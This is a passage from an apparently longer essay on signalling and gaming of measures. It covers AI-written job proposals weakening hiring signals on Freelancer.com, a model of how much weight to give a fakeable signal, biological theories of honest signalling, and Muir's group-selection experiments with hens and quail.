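In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this kind of signalling on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off digital tasks and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, which drew 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 divides the data into periods before and after AI writing tools.

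To measure how closely each proposal fitted its job, the researchers had a language model answer nine questions about it, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the post and understood the goal of the task. The other four covered general matters such as grammar and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. A proposal that was almost a copy of another by the same worker scored zero for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

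Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job post and when they applied. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. Although that is short, most applicants on a crowded site evidently thought it worth trying to spend less. Employers could see the proposal but not how long the worker had spent on the application.

Before ChatGPT, the proposals worked much as Spence's model would suggest. Raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation (about 3 points) improved the applicant's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, on a site where the average bid was about $149. The same worker scored higher on applications that took longer. Hired workers were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating for each standard deviation increase in their proposal's score. Much of that link disappeared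 once Galdin and Silbert controlled for the time spent, which suggests that the proposal was useful mainly as evidence of effort.

### When the letter stopped predicting good work

In April 2023 the site gave paying members a tool that wrote a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among users of the tool, those who spent longer on an application tended to get lower scores.

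By the spring of 2024, a one-standard-deviation stronger proposal was worth only as much to employers as a $15 price cut. Employers still cared somewhat about proposals, but they had less reason to, because a hired worker's proposal score no longer predicted a five-star rating. The sample of 1,659 later hires is fairly small, but large enough to make a link even a third as strong as the old one unlikely. The time workers spent on an application still predicted good work about as well as before, but employers could no longer identify careful applicants from their proposals.

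Proposals' scores became more spread out after AI tools arrived, because some workers used the tools and others didn't. Employers could still see differences between proposals, but could learn little about the workers from them.

These results all come from records of what people did on the site, but Galdin and Silbert's other main results depend on a model. They fitted a version of Spence's theory to the data from before ChatGPT, assuming that more able workers find it easier to put effort into an application. They then estimated each worker's ability from the worker's price and time. The estimated correlation between ability and proposal score was 0.55. Because they did not observe ability directly, this figure depends on the assumption that willingness to spend time on a proposal reflects ability. The link between effort and five-star ratings gives that assumption some support.

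They then simulated the same market without informative letters. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often than in the market before ChatGPT, and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay to accept a job, so they lost out when employers had little information besides price. The average winning bid fell by 5 percent, which roughly compensated employers for hiring weaker workers. Workers' total gains from the market fell by 4 percent, and the combined gains of workers and employers fell by about 1 percent.

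The simulation is best read as a limiting case because it removes the signal completely, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. It also leaves out any other effects AI may have had on the market, such as helping weaker programmers write better code.

### Does an AI-written letter help the applicant?

Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) studied the same website over a shorter period, from January to September 2023, using more than 5 million letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They used a simpler measure of tailoring: how much a letter's distinctive words overlapped with the job post's. Only some membership plans included the new writing tool, so they could compare workers with and without access to it, before and after its launch.

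Using the tool made letters much better tailored, by 1.36 standard deviations, and workers who had written the most generic letters improved the most. It also raised the chance that an employer would contact the applicant for a private chat by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of about 7 percent. This second result is less certain, because Cui and colleagues report it as significant at the 10 percent level but not at the stricter 5 percent level. The benefit also faded after two months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool's launch, and the estimate adjusts for that release by assuming how quickly its effects settled down. Without this adjustment, the estimate would be nearly twice as large.

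Across the whole market, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a chat fell by 51 percent, and the link between tailoring and getting a job offer fell by 79 percent, even though applicants used the tool for only about 17 percent of letters. A minority of letters can have this effect because employers can't tell which ones are AI-written. In the paper's model, an employer marks down every letter by the boost that the tool gives, multiplied by the chance that the applicant used it. Good letters written by hand get marked down too, and the best letters are marked down most because they are the most likely to be AI-written.

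In the spring of 2024, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues at Tilburg University in the Netherlands gave 137 students about an hour to write a letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies (*Labor Market Signals*). About half could use ChatGPT, and the researchers blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the company, who did not know about the experiment, graded each letter. Letters by students with access to ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on average, but the recruiters were not significantly more likely to say they would invite those students to an interview.

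ChatGPT improved the letters' opening and closing paragraphs, but recruiters' interest in an interview depended mostly on how clear the letter was and how well the applicant explained wanting the job. Students often asked ChatGPT for help explaining their motivation, but this had little effect on their grades for that part. Letters written with ChatGPT had almost 40 percent fewer language errors, but they used longer words and were harder to read.

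The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Freelancers wrote about ninety words to show that they had read a job post, which is easy to automate, and employers may not have known about the new tool at first. The students wrote more than four hundred words about themselves, for recruiters who by then probably expected some AI help. The Tilburg sample is also too small to rule out a moderate improvement in the chance of an interview. The recruiters in that study only stated how likely they were to invite someone, whereas Cui and colleagues could see whom employers contacted.

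Researchers disagree more sharply about why the benefit faded. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers may have learned to recognize AI-written letters. But in a second experiment by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at identifying letters written with ChatGPT's help. It seems more likely that employers came to trust all tailored letters less. When the researchers told recruiters which letters had involved AI, the best letters written without it got higher ratings and more invitations, while average and poor letters fared about the same. A trustworthy label would therefore restore some of the signal, though applicants who used AI would have an incentive to leave it off.

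### What employers use instead

On Freelancer.com, the obvious substitute was a worker's past reviews. Cui and colleagues found that the link between review scores and getting a chat grew by about 5 percent after the tool's launch, but the link between review scores and job offers did not grow. The shares of jobs that led to a chat, a hire or a completed task didn't noticeably change. They take this as a sign that employers switched to other evidence, at least for now.

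Galdin and Silbert's estimates are less reassuring, because in their simulation employers filled roughly as many jobs but chose worse people for them. Reviews helped predict five-star work both before and after ChatGPT. But reviews, the applicant's country and how quickly the applicant found the job post together accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in the kind of ability that letters had revealed. Reviews also don't help newcomers, who have none.

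Ordinary employers face the same difficulty, with many more applicants than before. Recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby cited by Axios (2026). Employers use AI to cope. In one survey, 58 percent of hiring managers used AI to screen CVs and applications, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026).

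In a survey by Willo, a company that sells video interviewing software, about 60 percent of respondents still relied mainly on CVs in hiring, 40 percent were moving away from them, and 10 percent had largely replaced them. When asked what they trusted, 68 percent chose interviews in which applicants describe how they handled real situations, and 55 percent chose practical demonstrations of skill. The survey had only a little over 100 respondents, according to Onrec, and Willo has a commercial interest in the results. But People Matters gives similar figures: 47 percent of hiring teams had started to probe more deeply in interviews, 32 percent were adding assessments, and only 14 percent were turning to software meant to detect AI writing.

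Interviews and skills tests restore the condition that Spence's model requires, that qualified applicants can do well with less effort than unqualified ones. An experienced programmer can answer questions about a past project with little preparation, while someone who has only claimed the experience would have to work hard to sound convincing. This works only if applicants answer for themselves, and SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, says that some now use AI to generate their interview answers in real time. Employers then have to supervise interviews, much as schools supervise exams.

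These methods also shift the work of screening from applicants to employers. A tailored letter took the applicant a few minutes to write and the employer only a glance to read, but an interview takes up the employer's time as well. SHRM reports that filling a job became slower and more expensive over the three years to 2025, although AI-written applications may be only part of the reason.

AI interviewers could bring the employer's cost back down. Axios reports that an AI system has already interviewed about 63 percent of American applicants. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each of 70,000 applicants. The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers and 17 percent more people still in the job after 30 days. The retention figure is more reassuring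 because it is verifiable and doesn't depend on how well applicants came across.

Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could also hire people for short trials and judge them by their work. Performance in a trial is hard to fake, but trials are slow, and an employer can't offer one to 291 applicants.

### How much weight to give a signal that some can fake

Employers who still read cover letters must decide how much weight to give them. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) studies this problem for evaluators in general, such as search engines whose rankings website owners try to influence. It shows that an evaluator should give a fakeable signal less weight than the data seem to justify.

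Suppose each applicant has a trait T that the employer cares about and a gaming skill G. The two are independent, and each has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The employer sees only a letter with a score X and estimates the trait as bX, where b is the weight on the letter. Applicants put more into gaming when the letter counts for more, so X = T + bG. The employer's error is then

bX − T = (b − 1)T + b²G,

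and the average squared error is

(b − 1)² + b⁴.

The (b − 1)² term shrinks as the employer raises b, the weight on the letter, toward 1. The b⁴ term grows with b, because a higher weight both encourages gaming and gives more credit for it. The total is lowest when b is about 0.59.

An employer who keeps resetting the weight to fit the latest data will end up at a different weight. In letters from before anyone was gaming, X equals T, so the right weight appears to be 1. Once the employer uses that weight, applicants start gaming, and the weight that best fits the new data is only 0.5. At 0.5 they game less, and the best-fitting weight rises to 0.8. In general, if the employer uses a weight of b, the best-fitting weight for the next round of data is 1/(1 + b²). The process settles at about 0.68, where these two weights are equal.

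The table splits the error at each weight into two parts. The first exists because gaming has made the scores less informative, and it would remain even if the employer used them as well as possible. The second comes from giving the scores too much or too little weight.

| Weight on the letter | Error from blurred scores | Error from the wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
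| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the letters the employer receives. Because it is the best weight for those letters, lowering it slightly does almost no harm. But even a small reduction makes applicants game less, which makes every letter more informative by an amount that is not negligible. The employer keeps gaining until the weight reaches 0.59.

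The employer will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. At that weight, applicants game their letters little enough to justify a weight of 0.74, so once the letters arrive, the employer will be tempted to give them more weight than promised. If applicants expect that, they will game more, and the weight will return to 0.68. The employer therefore needs a way to commit to the lower weight, such as a published scoring formula.

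A small employer gains nothing by promising to underuse cover letters. Applicants write their letters with the whole market in mind, so one firm that underuses them will make worse choices without reducing gaming. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about colleges that use admissions test scores, and suggest that competition between evaluators can make everyone's decisions less accurate. A large platform, or a government that sets rules for all employers, is better placed to make such a commitment.

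The argument depends on applicants differing in how much they game. If everyone inflated their letters by the same amount, the employer could subtract that amount and lose nothing. The argument also assumes that gaming skill is worthless to the employer. A firm that wants people who are good at using AI tools might welcome some of it in a letter. In the example, if gaming skill makes up more than about 38 percent of what the employer wants, the best weight is higher than the one the data lead to.

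AI tools make the problem worse than the example suggests because they make gaming so easy. Suppose applicants respond ten times as strongly to any given weight. The weight fitted to the data then settles at 0.2, with an average squared error of 0.80. The best weight is about 0.16, with an error of 0.77, compared with 1 for an employer who ignores the letters. Committing to a lower weight still helps, but much less of the letters' value can be saved. And if a tool is so convenient that applicants use it however little the letter counts, a lower weight won't discourage them.

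When an evaluator uses several signals, Frankel and Kartik's reasoning suggests that the largest cut in weight should go to the one that is easiest to fake. A credit score, for example, should depend more on how long someone has been borrowing than on how much of their credit they are using this month, if the length of the record is harder to manipulate. For an employer, that means giving a supervised work sample more weight relative to the cover letter than past hiring data alone would support.

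## Animal signals and whether honesty needs waste

Spence's model shows that an honest signal can be wasteful, and biologists have long argued about whether it has to be. Male birds display to females, chicks beg from their parents, and gazelles leap in front of predators. In each case, the receiver wants to know something it can't see directly, and the signaller would often gain by exaggerating. For decades, the standard explanation of why such signals stay honest was that producing them burdens the signaller.

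### Zahavi's handicap and Grafen's model

Darwin argued that a trait that endangers a male can still spread if it wins him enough mates, but he didn't explain why females would come to prefer it. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the danger itself makes the trait attractive. A male who survives despite a heavy, conspicuous tail has passed a test that a weaker male would fail, so a female who chooses him gets a strong mate. Zahavi later argued that signals have to be wasteful to be reliable, and that this handicap principle applies to all biological signals.

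The idea was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm it. Males in the model differ in quality and in how large a signal they grow, and females judge quality by the signal. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, reports that Grafen set a male's chance of survival equal to his quality raised to the power of his signal. Two males with qualities of 0.9 and 0.5 are both certain to survive with no signal. With a signal of 1, their chances are 0.9 and 0.5, and with a signal of 2 they are 0.81 and 0.25. Each extra unit of signal takes away a tenth of the higher-quality male's chance of survival and half of the other's. Higher-quality males therefore do best with larger signals, so females can infer quality from signal size.

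Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap, and most biologists accepted this. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that this was a misreading of his model. In the model, each male grows the signal that best balances mating against survival, so he has no reason to waste anything. Signals evolve because they attract mates, despite their cost. Penn and Számadó think the model supports a different idea that Zahavi published in 1977, that males adjust their displays to what their condition allows.

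### What honest signallers pay and what cheats would pay

The handicap principle merges the claim that honest signallers lose a lot by signalling with the claim that cheats would lose more than they gain. Only the second has to be true for signals to be honest.

Suppose any animal that sends a signal gains 3, as long as receivers believe it. The table shows what happens at different costs, where a negative cost means the signal is useful in itself.

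| Cost to a strong animal | Cost to a weak animal | Strong animal's net gain | Weak animal's net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | −2 | Honest, with no waste |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | −2 | Honest, but strong animals lose 2 |
| −1 | 5 | 4 | −2 | Honest, and good for strong animals anyway |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Both signal, so receivers learn nothing |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 | Neither signals |

If a strong animal loses nothing by sending the signal and a weak one would lose 5, only strong animals send it. Making strong animals lose 2 would not make the signal more honest. If both animals lose 2 by sending it, the signal doesn't show which one is strong, and receivers would soon stop rewarding it.

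Signals can also stay honest when all signallers lose the same amount by signalling, if some gain more from the reward than others. Suppose begging lowers any chick's fitness by 2, perhaps because the noise attracts predators. If a meal adds 3 to a hungry chick's fitness and 1 to a full chick's, only the hungry chick will beg.

Chisausky and colleagues describe a species of paper wasp in which the brokenness of the spots on a wasp's face indicates how well it fights. The markings probably take little energy to grow, but weak wasps with the face of a good fighter suffer more aggression from other wasps. Some biologists refuse to count a signal like this as costly signalling because it seems to burden honest wasps so little. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, argues that they should count it, since the punishment of cheats keeps it honest.

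### The trade-off function

Most real signals come in degrees. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) works out when such signals are honest. In its model, a signaller asks for an amount z of a resource such as food and gets a benefit B(z) from it. If the receiver could see the signaller's true condition, it would choose to give an amount ẑ, which may be less than the signaller wants. A trade-off function, T(z), covers every other effect, good or bad, that asking for z has on the signaller's fitness, so the signaller's total fitness is B(z) + T(z). The signal is honest if this total peaks at ẑ, because the signaller then does best by asking for that amount.

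For smooth functions, every T that achieves this has the form

T(z) = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …, with ε > 0.

B′ is the slope of the benefit and B″ its curvature. The term with B′ cancels what the signaller would gain by asking for slightly more than ẑ. The squared term makes the total fall on both sides of ẑ, so it peaks there. D is the loss or gain that the signal brings an honest signaller, and honesty does not restrict it.

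Suppose a chick gets a benefit of 6z − z² from z worms. It would like three, but its parent does best by giving it two. Suppose also that each worm it asks for beyond two lowers its fitness by 2, and each worm fewer raises it by 2. Asking for three would add 1 in benefit but subtract 2, and asking for one would lose 3 in benefit but add back only 2. The chick therefore asks for two and ends up with a fitness of 8. Adding a fixed amount D to its fitness, whatever it asks for, doesn't change its best request. If D is −1, it ends up with 7, and if D is 1, it ends up with 9. Honest signalling is costly when D is negative, free when D is zero, and beneficial when D is positive.

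The result also holds when the trade-off multiplies the benefit, as when a male's chance of survival multiplies his mating success. The formula changes somewhat, and D then affects the other terms, but there are still honest signals that do the signaller no harm and others that benefit it.

Earlier models found that honest signals were costly because they also assumed that larger signals always cost more and that the lowest-quality signallers send no signal and bear no cost. Together, these assumptions imply that every better signaller bears some cost. Számadó and colleagues accept that both may be realistic for some animals, but neither follows from honesty itself. Their own result describes behaviour close to an honest equilibrium, so it doesn't show whether evolution would get there. Whether a very large lie would benefit the signaller depends on terms not written out in the formula.

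### What remains of the handicap principle

Measurements of real animals also count against Zahavi's principle. Számadó and colleagues cite studies of the peacock's train, the principle's most famous example, in which the train didn't hinder movement and males with longer trains took off faster than males with shorter ones. Begging calls also take much less energy than biologists had assumed.

Even an honest signal that burdens the animal wouldn't confirm the principle, because the burden might not be what keeps the signal honest. To find out, researchers have to measure how much an animal would lose by signalling falsely. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, a study of cooperative fish, recommends making animals display unreliable signals and seeing what happens to them.

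The best defence of costly signals is *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018). Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen accept that honest signals can be nearly free, and ask when they become extravagant. They start with a trait that already increases with quality for practical reasons. For example, stronger males might fly best with longer tails. Once females begin to prefer long tails, males gain by growing them longer than is best for flight.

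How much strong males exaggerate their tails depends on how much the best length differs between strong and weak males. If it differs a lot, a weak male could pass as strong only by growing a tail far too long for him, so strong males hardly have to exaggerate. If it differs only a little, copying is easy, and strong males have to exaggerate much more to stand out. Let β be the increase in the best length for each extra unit of quality. With the model's other quantities set to 1, exaggeration in the highest-quality males approaches 1/β, and a tail that is g units too long multiplies a male's fitness by exp(−g²/2). When β is 2, the exaggeration approaches 0.5 and reduces these males' fitness by about 12 percent. When β is 0.5, it approaches 2 and reduces their fitness by about 86 percent.

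Biernaskie and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that this explains why barn swallows have modest tails and peacocks have enormous ones. The same idea suggests that an evaluator who starts with a measure closely tied to quality can avoid a wasteful contest between candidates.

The two camps now agree on most of the theory. Chisausky and colleagues reject the handicap principle as a general law but keep the handicap hypothesis, that some signals are honest and costly because costs rise faster for worse signallers. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023), in *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*, want to drop both, and in *A general signalling theory* (2025) they propose explaining honesty by trade-offs instead. Much of this dispute is about what to call a handicap, but finding out how many real signals are costly for honest animals requires measurement.

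### Stotting gazelles and signals that are hard to fake

Some signals, which biologists call indices, seem impossible to fake. For example, a spider can show a rival how heavy it is by shaking the web, because a heavier spider shakes it more. Chisausky and colleagues think that animals could fake most supposed indices, but would lose something by doing so. A red deer's deep roar indicates a long neck, which usually goes with a large body and fighting ability. A stag could grow a longer neck without becoming a better fighter, but it would probably lose more in other ways than it gained from scaring rivals.

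They make an exception for signals that directly display a quality. A bird can't perform an intricate dance without being agile, so the dance is an index of agility. It isn't an index of skill at finding food, even if agile birds tend to be good at that, because an agile bird could still have poor eyesight.

Stotting may be another index. A gazelle that sees a predator sometimes springs into the air with stiff legs, which makes it more visible and uses time and energy it could spend fleeing. A fit gazelle can delay and still escape, but a weak one might not. If stotting shows that the gazelle would be hard to catch, both animals benefit because the predator can avoid a hopeless chase.

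The evidence is suggestive:

- Cheetahs abandon more hunts when the gazelle stots, and are far less likely to make a kill if they chase it anyway.
- Thomson's gazelles don't stot when a predator is within about 40 metres, so stotting is unlikely to be a way of escaping quickly.
- Gazelles stot more at African wild dogs, which run their prey down, than at cheetahs, which rely on surprise. This fits a signal of stamina.

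The biologists John Maynard Smith and Clare FitzGibbon concluded that stotting most likely signals good condition, and Maynard Smith found it hard to see how it could be a handicap. Tim Caro was less convinced, and argued that gazelles stot to show the predator they have spotted it. That would also explain why cheetahs give up, but it would give gazelles more reason to stot at cheetahs than at wild dogs. Signalling condition is the better explanation, although none of these observations measures how much stotting would disadvantage a gazelle in poor condition.

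### Partly honest signals

A signal that only slightly reduces the signaller's fitness can also carry some information while many signallers cheat. Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, a simple model of begging, shows how. A child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. It can send a signal, which reduces its fitness, or stay quiet. Its parent then either gives the child a resource or keeps the resource.

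Suppose the resource is worth 0.8 to a needy child and 0.5 to a healthy one, and the parent loses 0.3 by giving it away. Because they are related, each counts half of the other's gains and losses as its own. The parent wants to help a needy child, since half of 0.8 is more than 0.3, but not a healthy one. After subtracting half of the parent's loss, a needy child gains 0.65 from the resource and a healthy one gains 0.35. If a child loses between 0.35 and 0.65 by signalling, only a needy child benefits from doing so, and the signal is fully honest.

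Now suppose a child loses only 0.1 by signalling, and one child in five is needy. Healthy children would signal too if parents always responded. But if every child signalled, parents would do better to stop giving, and then nobody would signal. The two sides can reach a balance in which all needy children and half of the healthy ones signal, and parents respond to two signals in seven. A healthy child who signals then gains 2/7 of 0.35 on average, which equals the 0.1 it loses.

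Biologists call this a hybrid equilibrium. One child in five is needy overall, compared with one in three of those that signal, and any child that stays silent is healthy. The signal wastes less than a third of what full honesty would require. But a parent in this example would do just as well by ignoring the signal and keeping the resource, so a signal can be informative without being much use to the receiver.

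Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, used simulations to test which outcome is more likely to evolve. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which children could use either a signal that wasted a lot of resources or one that wasted little, and let successful strategies spread from many random starting points. In the vast majority of versions, the partly honest equilibrium evolved more often than the fully honest, wasteful one.

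These results depend on the range of games sampled, and nobody had yet established that hybrid equilibria exist in nature. Such equilibria could be hard to recognize, because partial honesty can look like full honesty with some noise. Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013), in *Between cheap and costly signals*, propose experiments to tell the two apart. According to Kane and Zollman, the signs to look for include differences between individuals in how honestly they signal and how readily they respond.

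### An experiment with human players

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the competing theories on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, the computer assigned each player to be a high-quality signaller, a low-quality signaller or a receiver. The signaller chose one of two symbols to send to a receiver, who couldn't see the signaller's quality and decided whether to hand over a resource. Signallers earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource. Receivers earned the same for giving it to a high-quality signaller or refusing a low-quality one. Each game lasted 20 rounds.

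The researchers made nine versions of the game by varying two things. The first was whether high-quality signallers paid 100 forints for the stronger signal, sent it for free or received 100 forints for sending it. The second was how much more the stronger signal cost than the weaker one, which was zero for everyone, 1,500 forints for everyone, or 1,500 for low-quality signallers and 200 for high-quality ones. Only the last of these cost differences made the stronger signal worth sending for high-quality signallers but not for low-quality ones.

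| Version of the game | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| No difference in cost | 49% | 48% |
| Same difference for everyone | 56% | 52% |
| Larger difference for low quality | 71% | 58% |
| High-quality signallers receive 100 | 59% | 55% |
| High-quality signallers send it for free | 57% | 53% |
| High-quality signallers pay 100 | 60% | 52% |

Honesty depended strongly on whether faking was more expensive for low-quality players, and hardly at all on what high-quality players paid. Neither honesty nor the number of correct decisions differed significantly across the three payment levels.

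Receivers still did only a little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Players may have needed more than 20 rounds to learn, since honesty was still improving at the end. They also switched roles between rounds, which gave them a reason to be honest even when it didn't benefit them in that round, because they would soon be receivers themselves.

The experiment was also a fairly weak test of signal cost. Having to pay 100 forints was hardly a handicap when the prize was 1,200. Only one version both paid high-quality players 100 forints for the stronger signal and made it worth sending only for them. Those players could have had 300 forints for the weaker signal, so they still gave up 200 by sending the stronger one. The experiment supports the claim that a fixed payment makes no difference to honesty, but no version made the stronger signal more expensive than the weaker one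 for low-quality players alone.

### Making faking expensive

István Zachar, a critic of the handicap principle, recommends asking what someone would have to give up to fake a signal, rather than how much the signal costs, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*. An evaluator can ask the same about a metric. Making a test longer or an application more tedious burdens everyone, including the candidates the evaluator wants.

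Suppose a job is worth 3 units of effort to any applicant, and a convincing application takes a good applicant 1 unit and a weak one 2. Both will apply. If the employer added a tedious form that took everyone 1.5 units, weak applicants would need 3.5 and stay away, while good ones would need 2.5 and gain only 0.5. If the employer instead added a short work sample that took a weak applicant 1.5 units and a good one almost none, weak applicants would still stay away, but good ones would gain nearly 2.

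Penalties can also keep signals honest, as they do among wasps. A random check with a serious penalty for cheating places little burden on honest candidates, provided that it can distinguish them from cheats. Otherwise, honest candidates will sometimes be penalized too.

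## Breeding hens for eggs

Counting each hen's eggs is a risky way to choose which hens to breed when they share a cage. A hen can't fake an egg, but she can lay more by keeping the others from the feeder or injuring them, and the farmer may end up with fewer eggs in total. This requires no intention to cheat, as was also true of Sims's falling towers.

### A hen's effect on her cagemates

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, divide the influence of an animal's genes into two parts. The direct genetic effect, A_D, is what the genes do to the animal's own output. The social genetic effect, A_S, is what they do to the output of each companion. An animal in a group of n has n − 1 companions, so its total effect is

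A_D + (n − 1) × A_S.

Suppose a hen in a cage of nine has genes that let her lay 10 more eggs a year but make each of her eight companions lay 2 fewer. Her own score rises by 10, but the cage's total falls by 6 (10 − 8 × 2 = −6). If the breeder keeps choosing hens like her until every hen in the cage has these genes, each hen will gain 10 eggs from her own genes and lose 16 because of her companions' genes, so each will lay 6 fewer than before. In a cage of five, one hen with these genes would raise the cage's total by 2.

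Breeding from the best individual layers can still raise a flock's output. Suppose each cage holds n unrelated hens, and each extra egg a hen lays because of her genes reduces each companion's output by k eggs on average. The flock's output then changes in proportion to 1 − (n − 1)k. In a cage of nine, output falls if k is more than 1/8, and k is 1/5 for the hen in the example.

### Muir's experiment

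William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, scored whole cages instead. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes his programme, which began in 1982 with White Leghorns, a laying breed. The daughters of each rooster lived together in a nine-bird cage, with untrimmed beaks. Muir selected or rejected each family as a unit, based on how long its hens survived and how many eggs they laid. He housed an unselected control line of about the same size in single-bird cages.

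| Annual results in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per 100 days | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total weight of eggs per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Among the unselected control hens, which lived alone, 9.1 percent died in generation 6. The selected hens survived about as well in groups. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Longer survival accounted for most of the extra eggs, since a hen that lived 348 days at the old laying rate would have produced about 181 eggs.

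In the first generations, the flock improved by more than the chosen parents' lead over the average. That shouldn't happen if a hen's output depends only on her own genes. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) explain in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* that the daughters inherited better genes and also lived with better companions.

The design makes it hard to tell how much of the change was genetic. The control hens lived alone, so we can't compare the selected hens with an unselected flock in shared cages over the same years. Deaths from pecking vary a lot with conditions. Ellen and colleagues report a 20 percent difference in survival between birds of the same generation at two locations, so an unusually bad year at the start could explain part of the fall from 68 percent. Muir also housed relatives together and selected whole families,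 and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two choices.

In a popular version of the story, told in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Muir also bred a second line from the best hen in each cage. His own summary mentions only the unselected control. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later comparison with individually selected hens, which used commercial birds. Muir had started with a sample of a commercial line, and the researchers took another sample of that line 20 years after the first. In the meantime, the breeding company had kept selecting hens for their output in single-bird cages, where it could not see whether a hen would harm her cage-mates.

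The researchers kept the new commercial hens, the unselected hens and Muir's hens in 12-bird cages under full light, with their beaks untrimmed. By 58 weeks of age, 89 percent of the commercial hens had died, compared with 54 percent of the unselected hens and 20 percent of Muir's. Muir's hens also laid the most eggs in these cages, but in single-bird cages the commercial hens laid the most. This comparison is better evidence than the original trend because the three lines lived under the same conditions. Losses on commercial farms would be lower, since farmers trim beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking.

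Eggs and survival don't cover everything that matters to a hen. Muir, Cheng and Croney warn against using better-adapted hens to justify harsher conditions. A breeder might save energy by producing hens that don't bathe in dust, for example, but hens need dust baths to control parasites.

### The quail experiments

Muir next worked with Japanese quail, which are aggressive and mature in about six weeks. *Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding Programs* (Muir, 2005) compared two ways of selecting individual birds for their weight at six weeks. Sixteen birds shared each cage and received 240 grams of feed once a day in a trough about 15 centimetres long. The feed was enough for all of them if none was wasted, but in some cages dominant birds restricted access to it.

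Muir bred one line from the birds with the best estimated direct effects, as conventional breeding does. He bred the other from the birds with the best estimated total effects, which count a bird's effect on each companion 15 times. Purdue University's *Happy and passive means more productive animals* (2005) gives the results after 23 rounds of selection:

- With selection on direct effects alone, weight fell by 0.10 grams per hatch, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and mortality rose by about 0.32 percentage points per hatch.
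- With selection on total effects, weight rose by 0.52 grams per hatch and mortality stayed roughly level.

Estimates of the birds' genetic variation help explain why conventional selection did so badly. In the figures that Muir, Bijma and Schinckel use, one standard deviation in direct effects changes a bird's own weight by about 5 grams, while one standard deviation in social effects changes each companion's weight by only about 1 gram. Across a bird's 15 companions, that adds up to about 15 grams. Birds with good direct effects also tended to reduce their companions' weight, which by these estimates would cancel about three quarters of the gain from selecting on direct effects.

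Muir, Bijma and Schinckel then tested whether housing alone could fix the problem. They used the conventional method, which ignores social effects, on two groups of quail, one caged with half-siblings and the other with unrelated birds. If a bird died before weighing, usually because of fighting or pecking, they recorded its weight as zero.

Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in family cages and by 0.13 grams in mixed cages, a change too small to distinguish from zero. In the second half of the experiment, 6.6 percent of the birds in family cages died, compared with 8.5 percent in mixed cages. An aggressive bird in a family cage mostly hurts its relatives. Breeders use relatives' records to judge each bird, so the damage counts against the aggressor too.

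### When scoring the group fails

A group score is a poor measure of any one member if the members are unrelated. Suppose a hen's total effect is 9 eggs better than average. In her cage of nine, the expected output per hen is 1 egg above average if her companions are unrelated to her, 3 eggs if they are her half-sisters, and 5 if they are her full sisters, because sisters tend to share her good genes.

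Ellen and colleagues calculated how much one generation of selection would lengthen hens' lives under different methods, assuming the breeder is equally strict each time. They used genetic estimates from flocks with cannibalism. Genes that helped a hen survive tended to harm her companions in the crossbred hens but not in the purebred hens.

| What the breeder scores | Companions | Crossbred hens | Purebred hens |
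|---|---|---|---|
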